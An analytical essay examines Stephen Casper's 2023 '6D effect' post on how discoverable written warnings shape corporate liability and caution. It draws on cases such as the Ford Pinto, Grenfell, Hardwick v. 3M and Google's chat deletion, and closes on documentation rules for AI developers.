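# Stephen Casper's "6D effect": written warnings, corporate liability and AI companies

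## What the post argues, and the law it relies on

The 6D effect is the caution a company shows because a written warning could be used against it in court. The six Ds stand for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". The AI researcher Stephen Casper coined the phrase in November 2023, in a short blog post addressed to people who work on the most advanced AI systems. His argument applies to any company that makes something dangerous, and it is mostly about how lawsuits work.

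Casper was then a PhD student at MIT working on adversaries and interpretability in machine learning (Filan, 2023), which roughly means finding ways to make AI models fail and to work out what goes on inside them. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School.

Casper's *The 6D effect* (2023) takes about three minutes to read. LessWrong (2023), a discussion site on rationality and AI risk, lists it under 4 November 2023, and a copy also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for a wider readership. In June 2026 it had 288 points and ranked 46th by score in LessWrong's list of posts from 2023. Users wrote 6,264 posts that year, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

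Casper's post did not reach the final vote in LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on which older posts have lasted. Under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needs at least one written review to reach that vote. LessWrong shows none for Casper's post, and the post does not appear in the final ranking.

### How an email reaches a courtroom

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes pressure cookers finds during a test that the lid can unlock before the pressure has dropped. She emails her manager that someone could be burned and that a stronger spring would fix the latch. The manager does nothing. Two years later, a lid flies off and scalds a customer, who sues the company.

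In the United States, the customer's lawyers file a complaint. Unless the judge dismisses the case early, the two sides then move on to discovery, in which each must hand over relevant records to the other (English courts call this disclosure). Before any trial, the customer's lawyers can demand documents, send the company written questions and examine its employees under oath. A record is discoverable if the other side can obtain it in this way. The test in the federal courts is broad. The record must be relevant to a claim or defence, the work of finding it must be proportionate to the case, and no privilege may protect it. Emails, chat messages, drafts and test reports all qualify, even if the engineer never meant her email for outsiders. Herrick's *It only takes one document to bring down the house*, a law firm's advice to companies, describes such messages as the "evidence of choice"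 in litigation.

The judge decides which material from discovery to admit as evidence, so the jury may not see all of it. An email like the engineer's has a good chance of being admitted. The rule against hearsay bars many out-of-court statements when a lawyer offers them to prove that what they assert is true, but the customer's lawyers can offer this one simply to show that the manager had received a warning. Most civil suits settle before trial, so the email may matter earlier, when the company's lawyers read it and work out how much to offer.

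The email gives the customer's side proof of notice, which is knowledge of a danger that the law attributes to a company, for example because an employee reported it. It shows the date of the warning, its wording and the name of the person who received it. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company, so the cooker company may well have had notice from the day of the test, even without the email. But the customer's lawyers would then have to find the engineer, she would have to remember the conversation and be willing to testify, and the manager could swear that he didn't recall it.

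### What the customer must prove about knowledge

The value of that proof depends on the legal claim. To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that the company failed to take the reasonable care it owed and that this failure caused the injury. The customer need not show that anyone at the company knew about the faulty latch. It is enough that a reasonable manufacturer would have known, for example because ordinary testing would have revealed the fault. With the email, the customer's lawyers don't have to argue about what a reasonable manufacturer would have known, because they can show that the company did know and that its own engineer had proposed a cheap repair.

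Under strict liability, a maker is liable for a defective product whether or not it knew of the defect or was careless. If a single cooker left the factory with a cracked latch, the customer has to prove the crack and the injury it caused, and the company's state of mind doesn't matter. Strict liability is closer to negligence when the complaint is about the design of every cooker or a missing warning on the box. Courts in many American states then consider whether the maker could have foreseen the danger, or whether a safer design was practical, and the email becomes useful evidence again. It can also help to prove the defect itself.

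Punitive damages, by contrast, depend almost entirely on what the defendant knew. They are awarded to punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the harm. One ground for them in California is conscious disregard, which means going ahead despite knowing of a probable danger to others. The customer must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil claim, and must tie it to someone senior in the company. A warning that reached only a junior manager might not be enough, but it could be if it was forwarded to a vice-president who then approved the next shipment.

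*The 6D effect* sums all this up by saying it is "relatively hard" to hold a company liable for a risk when nobody can prove the company knew of it. That is a fair description of punitive damages, but it is only half right about negligence and a poor description of strict liability. For an ordinary defective product, then, a written warning may affect how much the company pays more than whether it pays.

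### Records that the other side never sees

Some written warnings stay out of the lawsuit because of privilege, the rule that keeps confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of discovery. If the engineer had written to the company's lawyer to ask whether the latch exposed the company to lawsuits, the customer would probably never read the message. Copying the lawyer on an email to her manager protects much less, because courts look at whether the purpose of the message was to get legal advice. Privilege covers only the communication, so the customer's lawyers can still ask the engineer under oath what she saw during the test.

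Other warnings are deleted under a retention policy, a company's rule on how long it keeps messages. If the cooker company deletes all email after a year, the deletion is lawful as long as nobody has reason to expect a lawsuit at that point and no other rule requires the company to keep the record. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it has to suspend the deletion and preserve whatever may be relevant. A company that destroys records after that point risks an adverse inference, a court's permission or instruction to assume that the destroyed evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it. For electronic records, US federal judges can go that far only if they find that the company meant to keep the evidence from the other side, so carelessness is not enough.

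All of this concerns records that once existed. If the manager had trained his staff to phone him about problems and never to write, there would have been no records to delete, and ordinarily no destroyed evidence from which a jury could draw an inference.

### The argument in four premises

Casper does not number his steps, but the post breaks down into four premises, the last of them a recommendation.

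1. A written warning makes a court likelier to hold the company liable.
2. Companies know this and avoid writing about risk.
3. Once a warning exists, fear of liability makes the company more careful.
4. Employees should therefore insist on writing, and safety-focused companies should have explicit policies on documenting all discussion of risk.

Casper supports the first premise with a few lines on discovery, as described above, and three examples: the litigation over the Ford Pinto, the Grenfell Tower fire in London and the industrial chemicals known as PFAS.

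For the second, he quotes a guide to "safe communication" from the legal website FindLaw. The guide's example is very close to the pressure cooker: an engineer notices a design flaw and emails his supervisor. The guide treats the email as the mistake because it may later implicate the company "with notice of the problem when a lawsuit arises". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote the same guide at greater length in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, including its warning about "cold hard facts" in the hands of an opposing attorney. They use it to support their case for laws that require documentation. They argue that such laws would produce a 7D effect, in which records open to outside scrutiny push developers to manage risks better. The guide and Herrick's article show that lawyers give companies this kind of advice, but not how many companies follow it.

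The third premise is the 6D effect proper, and Casper supports it by reasoning about incentives. Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Let *C* be the cost of redesigning the latch, *p* the chance that the latch injures someone who sues, *q* the chance that the company loses the suit, and *D* what it then pays. A company that looks only at money redesigns the latch when

*C* < *p* × *q* × *D*.

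Suppose the redesign costs $2 million and *p* is one in ten. With no record of a warning, the company expects to lose three such suits in ten and to pay $10 million when it does. The expected cost of keeping the latch is therefore $300,000, so the company keeps it. If the engineer's email is on file, the company expects to lose seven suits in ten, and punitive damages raise the bill to $40 million. The expected cost is now $2.8 million, so the redesign is cheaper, even though the latch is no more dangerous than before. But if the redesign cost $20 million, the company would keep selling the old latch despite the email.

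Casper is therefore using the word "duty" loosely. The company owed its customers reasonable care before anyone wrote anything, and the email gives it a stronger motive to take that care.

A warning can also make a company more careful simply by informing a manager who did not know about the latch, and a phone call would do the same. The 6D effect is only the extra caution that comes from having the warning on record, so measuring it requires separating it from the effect of the information itself. Casper does not try to do this. He also does not describe a company that grew more careful after an email. In his three examples, as he tells them, the companies had warnings and ignored them. This is partly unavoidable, since a company that fixes its latch leaves no lawsuit to cite, but it means that the examples support the first premise and not the third.

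In the fourth premise, Casper advises employees of companies that do risky things to insist on discussing dangers in documented form and, if an accident they predicted happens, to point out that they predicted it. He adds, noting that this is not legal advice, that someone who suffers retaliation for this (punishment for raising or reporting a concern) may have legal recourse. His advice is also for companies that put safety first, among which he counts those building frontier AI.

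*The 6D effect* also contains three side notes. First, Casper writes that any discoverable message can produce the effect, but a warning from one of the company's own employees is especially powerful. One reason is that, under the law of notice, courts can readily count what the engineer knows about latches as the company's knowledge, because she knows it as part of her job. A stranger's letter has to reach someone in the company who ought to have acted on it. Second, Casper says that whoever gave the warning should bring the document to the court's attention during discovery. In practice, that usually means taking it to the injured person's lawyers, because the parties run discovery between themselves and the judge steps in mainly to settle disputes. Third, he thinks someone who knows of a hazard has an ethical obligation to tell the company, but no obligation to help fix it without pay.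 That fits an outside researcher who finds a fault better than it fits an engineer on a salary.

### Two responses to the same fear

Premises 2 and 3 describe conflicting effects of a company's fear that a written warning could be used against it in court. The fear leads the company to stop people from writing warnings down in premise 2, and to fix the danger in premise 3. Casper calls the avoidance of written records an "unfortunate consequence" of how discovery works and the caution in premise 3 a "silver lining", but he does not say which effect is larger.

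Both can be true of the same company at different times. Once the engineer has sent her email, the manager cannot safely get rid of it if a lawsuit is in prospect, and with $2.8 million at stake the redesign looks attractive. But he can ask his staff to phone him in future, which costs almost nothing and brings the expected cost of ignoring the next fault back down towards $300,000. One email could then lead to a safer latch, but also to silence about the valve, the handle and whatever else the engineers find later. Discouraging writing also makes it harder for the company's managers to learn what is wrong with their products, but that harm takes longer to appear than a verdict.

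With his fourth premise, Casper tries to make companies cautious without discouraging them from putting risks in writing. An engineer who insists on writing leaves her manager no choice about whether a record exists, at some risk to herself. A company whose policy is to document every discussion of risk loses the protection of having nothing on file, while a competitor that tells its engineers to phone instead keeps it. The post gives the first company no reason to accept that disadvantage beyond its own concern for safety.

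## Does a written warning make a company liable?

Casper supports his first premise with three examples in which, he says, companies had to pay damages because they ignored documented warnings. Only the first, the Ford Pinto case, ended in a judgment against the company, and even there the documents affected the amount of damages more than whether Ford was liable.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. Grimshaw and Gray's family sued Ford, and after a six-month trial a jury found for them.

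Tamura (1981), writing for the California appeals court that upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, described a fuel tank that sat behind the rear axle, where bolt heads could puncture it in a collision. Ford had crashed prototypes and finished cars to see whether they would meet a proposed federal standard, and the tank failed at about 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made it safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The test results went up the chain of command to the officials who approved production. An appeals court must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won, so this is the plaintiffs' version of events.

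The most damaging document was exhibit 125, a report Ford engineers wrote for an April 1971 meeting chaired by a vice-president. The engineers recommended delaying the fitting of a protective "flak suit" or a bladder for the tank to all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976. The part cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. Tamura thought it reasonable to infer that managers knew of a cheap fix and put it off to increase profits. But exhibit 125 was a cost plan, not a warning. The proposed delay also didn't affect Gray's car, which Ford built in October 1971, before either date.

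Exhibit 125 is easy to confuse with a more famous memo in which Ford valued each burn death at $200,000 and found a safer design too expensive. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) points out that the more famous memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions.

The Gray family did not have to prove that anyone at Ford knew of the danger, because their claim went to the jury under strict liability alone. They won $559,680, and the crash tests helped them show that the design was defective. They could not get punitive damages, because California did not allow them in a suit over a death. Grimshaw won about $2.5 million in compensation for negligence and strict liability, plus $125 million in punitive damages, for which he had to prove conscious disregard. The trial judge told him to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial.

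Even after that cut, punitive damages roughly doubled what Ford owed, from $3.1 million to $6.6 million. The Grays' award suggests that Ford would have owed the first $3.1 million whatever its managers knew. Ford wanted the jury to apply the "clear and convincing" standard to malice, the state of mind that California requires for punitive damages. The courts refused, but California adopted that standard in 1987, so proof of knowledge would probably matter more to a plaintiff today.

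The plaintiffs' main witness on what managers knew was Harley Copp, a former executive who had been in charge of Ford's crash tests. Copp told the jury that Ford had forced him into early retirement for speaking out on safety. Ford said the reasons were unsatisfactory work and unexplained absences. Tamura held that the jury could hear Copp's account because firing a senior engineer for advocating safety was a sign of management's attitude to safety, and so was relevant to malice. Ford's lawyers tried to discredit Copp by questioning him at length about his work, which allowed the plaintiffs to tell the jury about his long campaign for safer cars, including a conversation with Henry Ford II and his testimony to a Senate committee.

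This somewhat supports Casper's advice to employees, since a company that punishes someone for warning about a danger may be creating evidence against itself. But while the evidence helped Grimshaw, the ruling did nothing for Copp, who had already lost his job.

### Grenfell Tower

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in a block of flats in June 2017. In 2023, some 900 claimants settled their civil claims against 22 parties, including companies and public bodies, for about £150 million. The settlement was not a finding of liability, and the negotiations were private, so outsiders cannot tell how much any particular document added to the sum.

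The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes several written warnings inside the French subsidiary of Arconic, which made the cladding panels on the tower. The inquiry found that the panels, which had a polyethylene core, were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

In July 2006, Colin Southgate, Arconic's UK sales representative for the panels, emailed a senior executive and several colleagues, including Claude Wehrle, later its technical manager. Southgate pointed out that the fire certificate they were using was for an older product. He admitted that Arconic had given customers certificates that did not apply to what they were buying, to see if that would keep them happy, and he worried that the company was misleading the market. A colleague replied the next day that two other products were being tested. The inquiry found no sign that anyone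 arranged tests on the product Southgate had written about.

Wehrle's emails were more direct than Southgate's, which was about paperwork more than fire. Arconic had tested the panels in 2004 in two forms, riveted flat to a frame and folded into "cassettes" that hang on rails. The cassettes, which were the form used on the tower, did worse. In July 2011, Wehrle wrote that "we know" the material in cassette form "has a bad behaviour exposed to fire", according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell cladding manufacturer offered combustible product unless forced not to, inquiry hears*. In another email, he told colleagues to keep the panels' shortfall against a fire standard "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!" Claude Schmidt, who testified for the company, accepted that showing only the riveted result to the body that certified the panels could be seen as a misleading half-truth, as Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower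 Inquiry diary week 24* reports.

In this case, the people who gave the warnings and the people who received them worked for the same company, and the residents learned of the warnings only after the fire. Arconic argued that a French law against supplying commercial information for foreign proceedings prevented it from handing over many of its records. The warnings came to light through a criminal investigation rather than the ordinary exchange of documents in a civil suit. The Metropolitan Police used two European Investigation Orders, a power that an injured customer's lawyers do not have, to get documents from the company's offices in France, and passed them to the inquiry.

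The inquiry concluded that senior people at Arconic knew by July 2006 that they had no valid fire certification for the panels with that coating, and that their marketing was likely to mislead customers. It also concluded that Arconic deliberately concealed from the market how dangerous the cassettes were. These findings are severe and rest largely on emails, but a public inquiry in Britain has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability. Arconic responded that its subsidiary had cooperated fully with the inquiry, and that it had contributed to settlements along with other parties.

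Grenfell is therefore good evidence that internal emails can establish what a company knew. It is weaker evidence that a written warning makes a company liable, because no court decided the civil claims, and 22 parties with very different records paid to settle them.

### Hardwick v. 3M

Casper's third example, the PFAS case *Hardwick v. 3M*, does not support his argument. He writes that it ended in a ruling against the company, but it was still pending when he wrote and later ended in the companies' favour.

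Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter who had used foam containing PFAS, sued 3M and nine other companies over traces of the chemicals in his blood. In March 2022, a federal judge in Ohio certified a class, which allowed Hardwick to sue on behalf of other people in the same position. This was a victory for him, but it did not decide whether 3M had done anything wrong. On 27 November 2023, about three weeks after Casper's post, the appeals court ordered the judge to dismiss the case because Hardwick lacked standing, the right to bring a claim. He had not plausibly shown that the chemicals in his blood came from any particular defendant.

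An internal email warning can prove that a company knew its chemical was harmful, but the plaintiff still has to connect the chemical in his blood to that company.

None of the three cases depended on a single email. The Pinto plaintiffs had crash-test results, a film of one of the tests, several internal reports and testimony from a former executive. Several people wrote the Grenfell emails over several years. *Hardwick* never went to trial.

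A memo by Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, would have been a better example for Casper. In 1973, Ivey estimated that preventing fuel fires in crashes was worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. Lawyers were still using the memo against GM in the 1990s. In a Georgia case about a pickup truck, the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, and Viscusi cites interviews in which jurors kept repeating that "they knew". An appeals court threw out the verdict. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had also heard about the memo awarded $4.8 billion, but the judge cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion. As with the Pinto, the juries reacted to the documents much more strongly than the judges would allow. A company estimating what a memo might cost it should probably not rely on the jury's figure, though it may have to settle while an award that large is still possible.

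### Mock jurors and risk analyses

Court cases can't show what a jury would have done without the document, but an experiment can, at least in principle. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, thought that juries were punishing carmakers for having studied a risk at all. He tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) on almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service.

Each person read one version of a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $40 million ($400 a car) and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. The company had decided against it. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, each person said whether to award them and how much. The versions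 differed in whether and how the company had weighed the cost against the lives. Viscusi later tested two more versions on 206 other people. In one, a staff engineer had done the analysis, but the company said it had never used the analysis. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led to other safety improvements.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
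|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with the benefits of similar studies explained | 76% | $1 million |

According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, analysing the risk made punitive damages more frequent. But Viscusi's own later summary, the source of the figures above, reports a change mainly in the amounts awarded.

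The two middle rows are surprising because a company that valued lives nearly four times as highly received a much larger penalty. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. Jurors saw $3 million in the company's files and felt they had to go well above it. If he is right, some of the increase has nothing to do with what the company knew. An engineer's email about a latch that might fail contains no price for a human life, so it would not produce that part of the increase.

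Viscusi also blames hindsight, arguing that jurors weigh a death against a few dollars' worth of parts, whereas the company had faced only a small probability of a death. MacCoun's published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results for the sake of argument but doubts that explanation. Strictly speaking, hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an outcome was once you know it. To detect it, a researcher has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. Everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew that the accident had happened, and he had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been any likelier. He varied the company's reason for not spending the money. MacCoun suggests that jurors may have a different idea of blame from economists, and object to a company that trades lives for money even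 when its arithmetic is sound.

MacCoun's reading fits Casper's premise better than Viscusi's does. If jurors punish a company for knowingly choosing the cheaper option, an ignored warning should anger them too, because it shows that the company had a choice.

But the experiment tests the premise only indirectly. Its story told participants that the families had already won compensation, so they weren't deciding whether the company was liable. Even the company that did no analysis "thought there might be some risk", and 85% of people wanted to punish it. In the version closest to Casper's subject, a staff engineer did a study that the company didn't use. This raised the median award from $1 million to $3 million, but the share of people who wanted to punish the company rose by only four points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The engineer's study also compared costs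 and benefits rather than plainly stating that someone might get hurt.

The usual doubts about mock juries also apply. The participants read a page of text and answered alone, without hearing lawyers or talking to other jurors. MacCoun warns that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a 2002 book that includes the experiment, notes that ExxonMobil paid for part of the research by the book's authors. Exxon had good reason to want smaller punitive awards, having lost a $5 billion verdict over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

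I would not read the exact amounts as a forecast of what a jury will do.

### Does the email add anything to the engineer?

Several readers of Casper's post asked why an engineer would need an email to show that she warned her boss. If she is willing to give the email to the other side's lawyers, she is presumably also willing to testify, and she could tell the jury about the warning herself.

The commenter who pressed this point hardest expected the company not to deny that the engineer had spoken up. If its lawyers said she must be lying because she had no record, the other side would produce the company's own rules against putting risks in writing, and the jury would see why the record was missing. The company would do better to admit the conversation and say that other engineers had disagreed with her. On this view, the email proves something that nobody would have disputed. An engineer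 who still wanted proof could keep a dated journal without breaking company policy.

Another commenter thought this was naive because the manager could deny it or say she had never made it sound serious. If colleagues backed him up, it would be her word against theirs. The commenter pointed out that whistleblowers go to great lengths to keep copies of their messages, and claimed that lawyers seldom take such cases without documents. The first commenter offered to reconsider if anyone could name a case in which a company had attacked a witness for lacking records that its own policy would have deleted, but nobody in the discussion did.

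Copp's testimony partly supports each of them. He told the jury about conversations in which two Ford engineers had worried about the fuel tank and complained that managers would not change the design if it cost money. These warnings were spoken, and the jury learned of them years later from Copp's memory. Ford's lawyers attacked his reasons for leaving, and Tamura does not describe them as arguing that the conversations could not have happened because nobody wrote them down.

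Still, Tamura did not rely on Copp's word alone. He also cited exhibit 125, an earlier report that described the Pinto as the car line with the "most difficulty" in meeting the proposed standard, and two crash tests that engineers had requested to show the advantage of moving the tank. Copp's successor also admitted that the test results had gone to his superiors. This support mattered because Ford was presenting Copp as a bad employee with a grudge. Copp was also an unusually good witness, because a lower-ranking engineer could have testified that she raised the problem, but probably not what the vice-presidents knew when they approved the car.

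The plaintiffs were also lucky to find Copp, whom their lawyers first met in January 1977, more than four years after the crash. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry was less lucky with Wehrle, the most important witness from Arconic, who lived in France and refused to give evidence in person. The inquiry had no means of compelling him. It had his emails and his written statement, which it did not always believe, but it decided that the documents were enough for "clear conclusions with a high degree of confidence".

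That is a better argument for the email than any in the comments. But the papers that supported Copp were mostly test results and planning reports that Ford's engineers had to produce to design a car, not warnings that someone had insisted on putting in writing.

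## Does the company fix the danger or stop the writing?

A company can avoid writing down an engineer's worry about a latch more easily than it can avoid producing a crash-test report, and some lawyers advise companies not to put such worries in writing.

FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, the guide Casper quotes, advises companies to encourage phone calls or meetings when employees have concerns about a product, train staff to write accurately, stop them from admitting liability or even using the word "liability", limit who gets copied on an email, and deal with "bad" documents immediately.

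Much of this is about loose wording. A sarcastic email can look like a confession to someone who reads it years later, and an engineer who writes that the company is "liable" is giving a legal opinion he isn't qualified to give. The guide partly blames "misuse of legal vocabulary" even in its example of the engineer who emails his supervisor. Casper and colleagues cut those words when they quoted the passage in 2025, which makes the guide look more sinister than it is. But they also cut "with notice of the problem", the most revealing phrase in the passage. An engineer who avoids every legal term and writes only that the latch opens under pressure has still given the company notice, just as he would by phoning, except that a phone call leaves no proof.

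The advice on dealing with bad documents is closer to the caution Casper hopes for. FindLaw calls addressing the issues they raise an "essential first step in limiting liability", which for the pressure cooker would mean a stronger spring. But FindLaw then recommends remedying "discrepancies or inadvertent admissions" in the document, which a company could do without changing the latch.

Unlike some other defence lawyers, who recommend writing less, Maskin (2012) argued in *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance* that companies need better documents. A jury may suspect that a company with no records didn't think a decision through, or had something to hide. The company also loses the papers that would have shown it behaving responsibly. When an employee raises a problem in writing, Maskin wants the supervisor to "close the loop" with a second document showing that the company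 analysed the problem and dealt with it. A supervisor who has to write that a problem is solved has a reason to solve it, but could instead look for an engineer who thinks there is no problem. Maskin still advises employees to call rather than write when a document on a sensitive subject is unnecessary.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) similarly argue to AI developers that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability, citing research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field. This is a good reason to keep records if a company acts on its warnings, but one that expects to ignore some of them has more to gain by not writing them down.

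### Google's disappearing chats

Google's recent antitrust cases show how far one large company took this kind of advice.

In 2008, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo warning them about writing things that opponents could use against the company in court. That September, Google set many of its internal chats to "history off", so its system deleted them after 24 hours. In training later known as "Communicate with Care", it steered employees away from discussing sensitive subjects by email. Google also advised employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", along with metaphors about war and sport, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Most of the messages that came out in court concern competition, but one employee also advised discussing privacy in person and not writing about it without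 consulting a lawyer.

A company must suspend routine deletion once it expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files a complaint, as Adams explains in *Reconsidering Spoliation Doctrine Through the Lens of Tort Law*. One appeals court held that a railway should have kept its dispatch recordings after a serious accident, because it knew that such accidents often led to litigation. In another case, a letter from one software company to another about possible licence breaches did not create this duty, because it didn't suggest that a lawsuit was likely. Under the federal rule in force since 2015, a company that was merely careless does not face an adverse inference, but the judge can still order measures to repair the harm to the other side if the lost records can't be replaced.

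The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. The department says that until February 2023, Google continued to delete the chats of employees who were supposed to be preserving evidence. Three federal judges have criticised Google's handling of evidence but responded differently.

Judge James Donato heard a suit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over Google's app store. He found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve its chats, so he gave the jury a "permissive" instruction, which allowed but did not require jurors to assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic on all 11 counts in December 2023, as reported in The Irish Times' *How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment* (2024). It is not publicly known how much the instruction contributed to the verdict.

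Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised web search, was "taken aback" by its efforts to avoid a paper trail. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* quotes his remark that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". Google had also taught them to copy in-house lawyers on any written message about certain contracts, and it withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged before later handing them over. Mehta declined to impose sanctions because the ones the government wanted would not have changed his view of Google's liability, but he said that Google might not be so lucky next time. Reuters' *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) describes the rebuke as a warning to other companies.

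Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* reports that Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's case over online advertising, wrote that Google's disregard of the rules "may well be sanctionable". In June 2025, Edelman concluded in *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* that Google had faced no real penalty. That is slightly unfair to Donato, but the record would probably not frighten a company weighing the risk.

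Google lost both the Epic and the search cases despite its silence. But in the search case, Mehta could rule against it based on its contracts and market position, without deciding what it had intended. Punitive damages for ignoring a warning depend much more on what managers knew, so silence may protect a manufacturer better than it protected Google. Witnesses won't always supply what the written record lacks. In an earlier copyright suit, Google's co-founder Larry Page answered "I don't recall" 132 times.

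The threat of sanctions had some effect. Seven days after the government announced it would seek them, Google began saving chats by default for employees under a preservation order, according to the Justice Department.

### When silence is cheaper

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a company might fix a danger after an email and still prefer that nobody had written one. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $20 million of harm. Without a written warning, the victims win 40% of the time. With one, they win 80% of the time, and half of all accidents also lead to $30 million in punitive damages. The company's expected costs are then:

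Without a record: 5% × 40% × $20m = $0.4m

With a record: 5% × (80% × $20m + 50% × $30m) = $1.55m

A complete fix costs $1 million. The company can also forbid employees to write about dangers, which costs $50,000 and, for now, always works.

| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Has a warning on file and ignores it | $1.55m |
| Has a warning on file and fixes the danger | $1m |
| Forbids writing and does nothing | $0.45m |

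Once the email exists, the company fixes the danger, as Casper's third premise predicts. But if it sets a policy beforehand, it forbids written warnings, as his second premise predicts. An expected penalty of more than $0.55 million for missing records would lead it to allow them. If courts could impose the penalty only after an accident, it would have to exceed $11 million each time.

The rules on destroyed evidence are unlikely to penalize a company whose employees wrote nothing down. Google got into trouble because its employees wrote to each other and its software then deleted the messages.

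An engineer who ignores the ban doesn't change the company's calculation much either. Suppose employees still put half of their warnings in writing, and the company fixes those dangers. Its average cost is $0.75 million, still less than the $1 million it would pay if they put every warning in writing. The ban stops being worthwhile only when employees break it more than nine times in ten. Casper's advice to insist on writing can therefore make particular products safer while leaving the company with a financial reason to discourage written warnings.

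The ban saves the company money in this example because some victims lose for lack of proof. If victims won every case, with or without a record, doing nothing would cost $1 million and the ban would raise that to $1.05 million, so the company would do better to fix the danger. Strict liability raises victims' chances of winning without a record.

A company can also avoid learning about a danger. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, worry that the law may encourage AI developers to do this. Some forms of liability for what a chatbot writes, such as defamation of a public figure, depend on what someone knew. A developer that trains its model to stop making a particular false claim may create evidence that it knew about the claim, so it may face less legal risk if it never checks its model's output.

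Companies have less incentive to stop writing warnings down when courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Taking precautions can also help a developer defend against a negligence claim. For defamation by AI, Henderson and colleagues propose that courts ask whether the developer used standard methods for reducing the risk, instead of considering its state of mind.

### Louder train horns

With the same numbers, a record can make a company too careful. The danger does $1 million of harm on average, but after the email the company would pay up to $1.55 million to remove it.

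A commenter on Casper's post who works on train systems described what sounds like a real case. US regulations set a range for the volume of a train's horn, which the commenter considers too loud for residential areas. Drivers used to be able to sound the horn more softly, but only the full blast met the standard. Then someone pointed out in an email that drivers could break the rules by sounding it too softly. New trains now have louder horns. The commenter says this saves no lives and annoys everyone who lives near a railway, but it spares the lawyers from having to argue about the email in court.

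The commenter meant this as a complaint, but it is the only example in the post or its comments of a company changing a product because of an email, the kind of evidence the third premise requires. It is a single anecdote, though, and the company may have feared the regulator as much as a jury.

The commenter also blamed this way of thinking for Positive Train Control, an automatic braking system that cost the industry a lot of money and, by the commenter's estimate, saves perhaps one life a year. That example fits less well, because Congress ordered railways to install the system in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people.

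The LessWrong moderator who curated the post worried more broadly that organisations would find it much harder to get anything done if many employees followed Casper's advice. The moderator called the advice "in some sense a defection", presumably because an employee who follows it exposes colleagues to legal trouble.

Other commenters thought company lawyers worried less about real warnings than about speculation. One recalled an email thread of wild guesses in which a company lawyer reminded everyone about discovery and told anyone with direct knowledge of a genuine problem to follow the communication policy. Another had suggested copying a database in breach of its owners' terms, arguing that the owners were breaking their own obligations by refusing to sell it. The lawyers didn't dispute his reasoning, but asked him to keep it out of discoverable channels because proving it in court would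 cost money.

A wild guess can hurt the company even if it turns out to be wrong, according to a reply to a reader who had objected that only a correct one could. The guess need only fit a future plaintiff's story. The company's lawyers then have to answer it, even if the claim is baseless, and the company may pay to settle a case it would have won.

If most companies apply their rules in this way, silence reduces safety less than Casper fears. But it is hard to tell a warning from speculation when it is written. The engineer at the cooker company saw a lid unlock too early in a test, yet a cautious lawyer could call her email about it speculation until a customer is burned.

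### The 7D effect

By 2025, Casper's answer to companies suppressing written warnings was to take away their choice about whether to keep records. The 7D effect in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* depends on records that the law requires and outsiders can examine.

Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Limited knowledge of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require records sooner, because the records supply the missing evidence.

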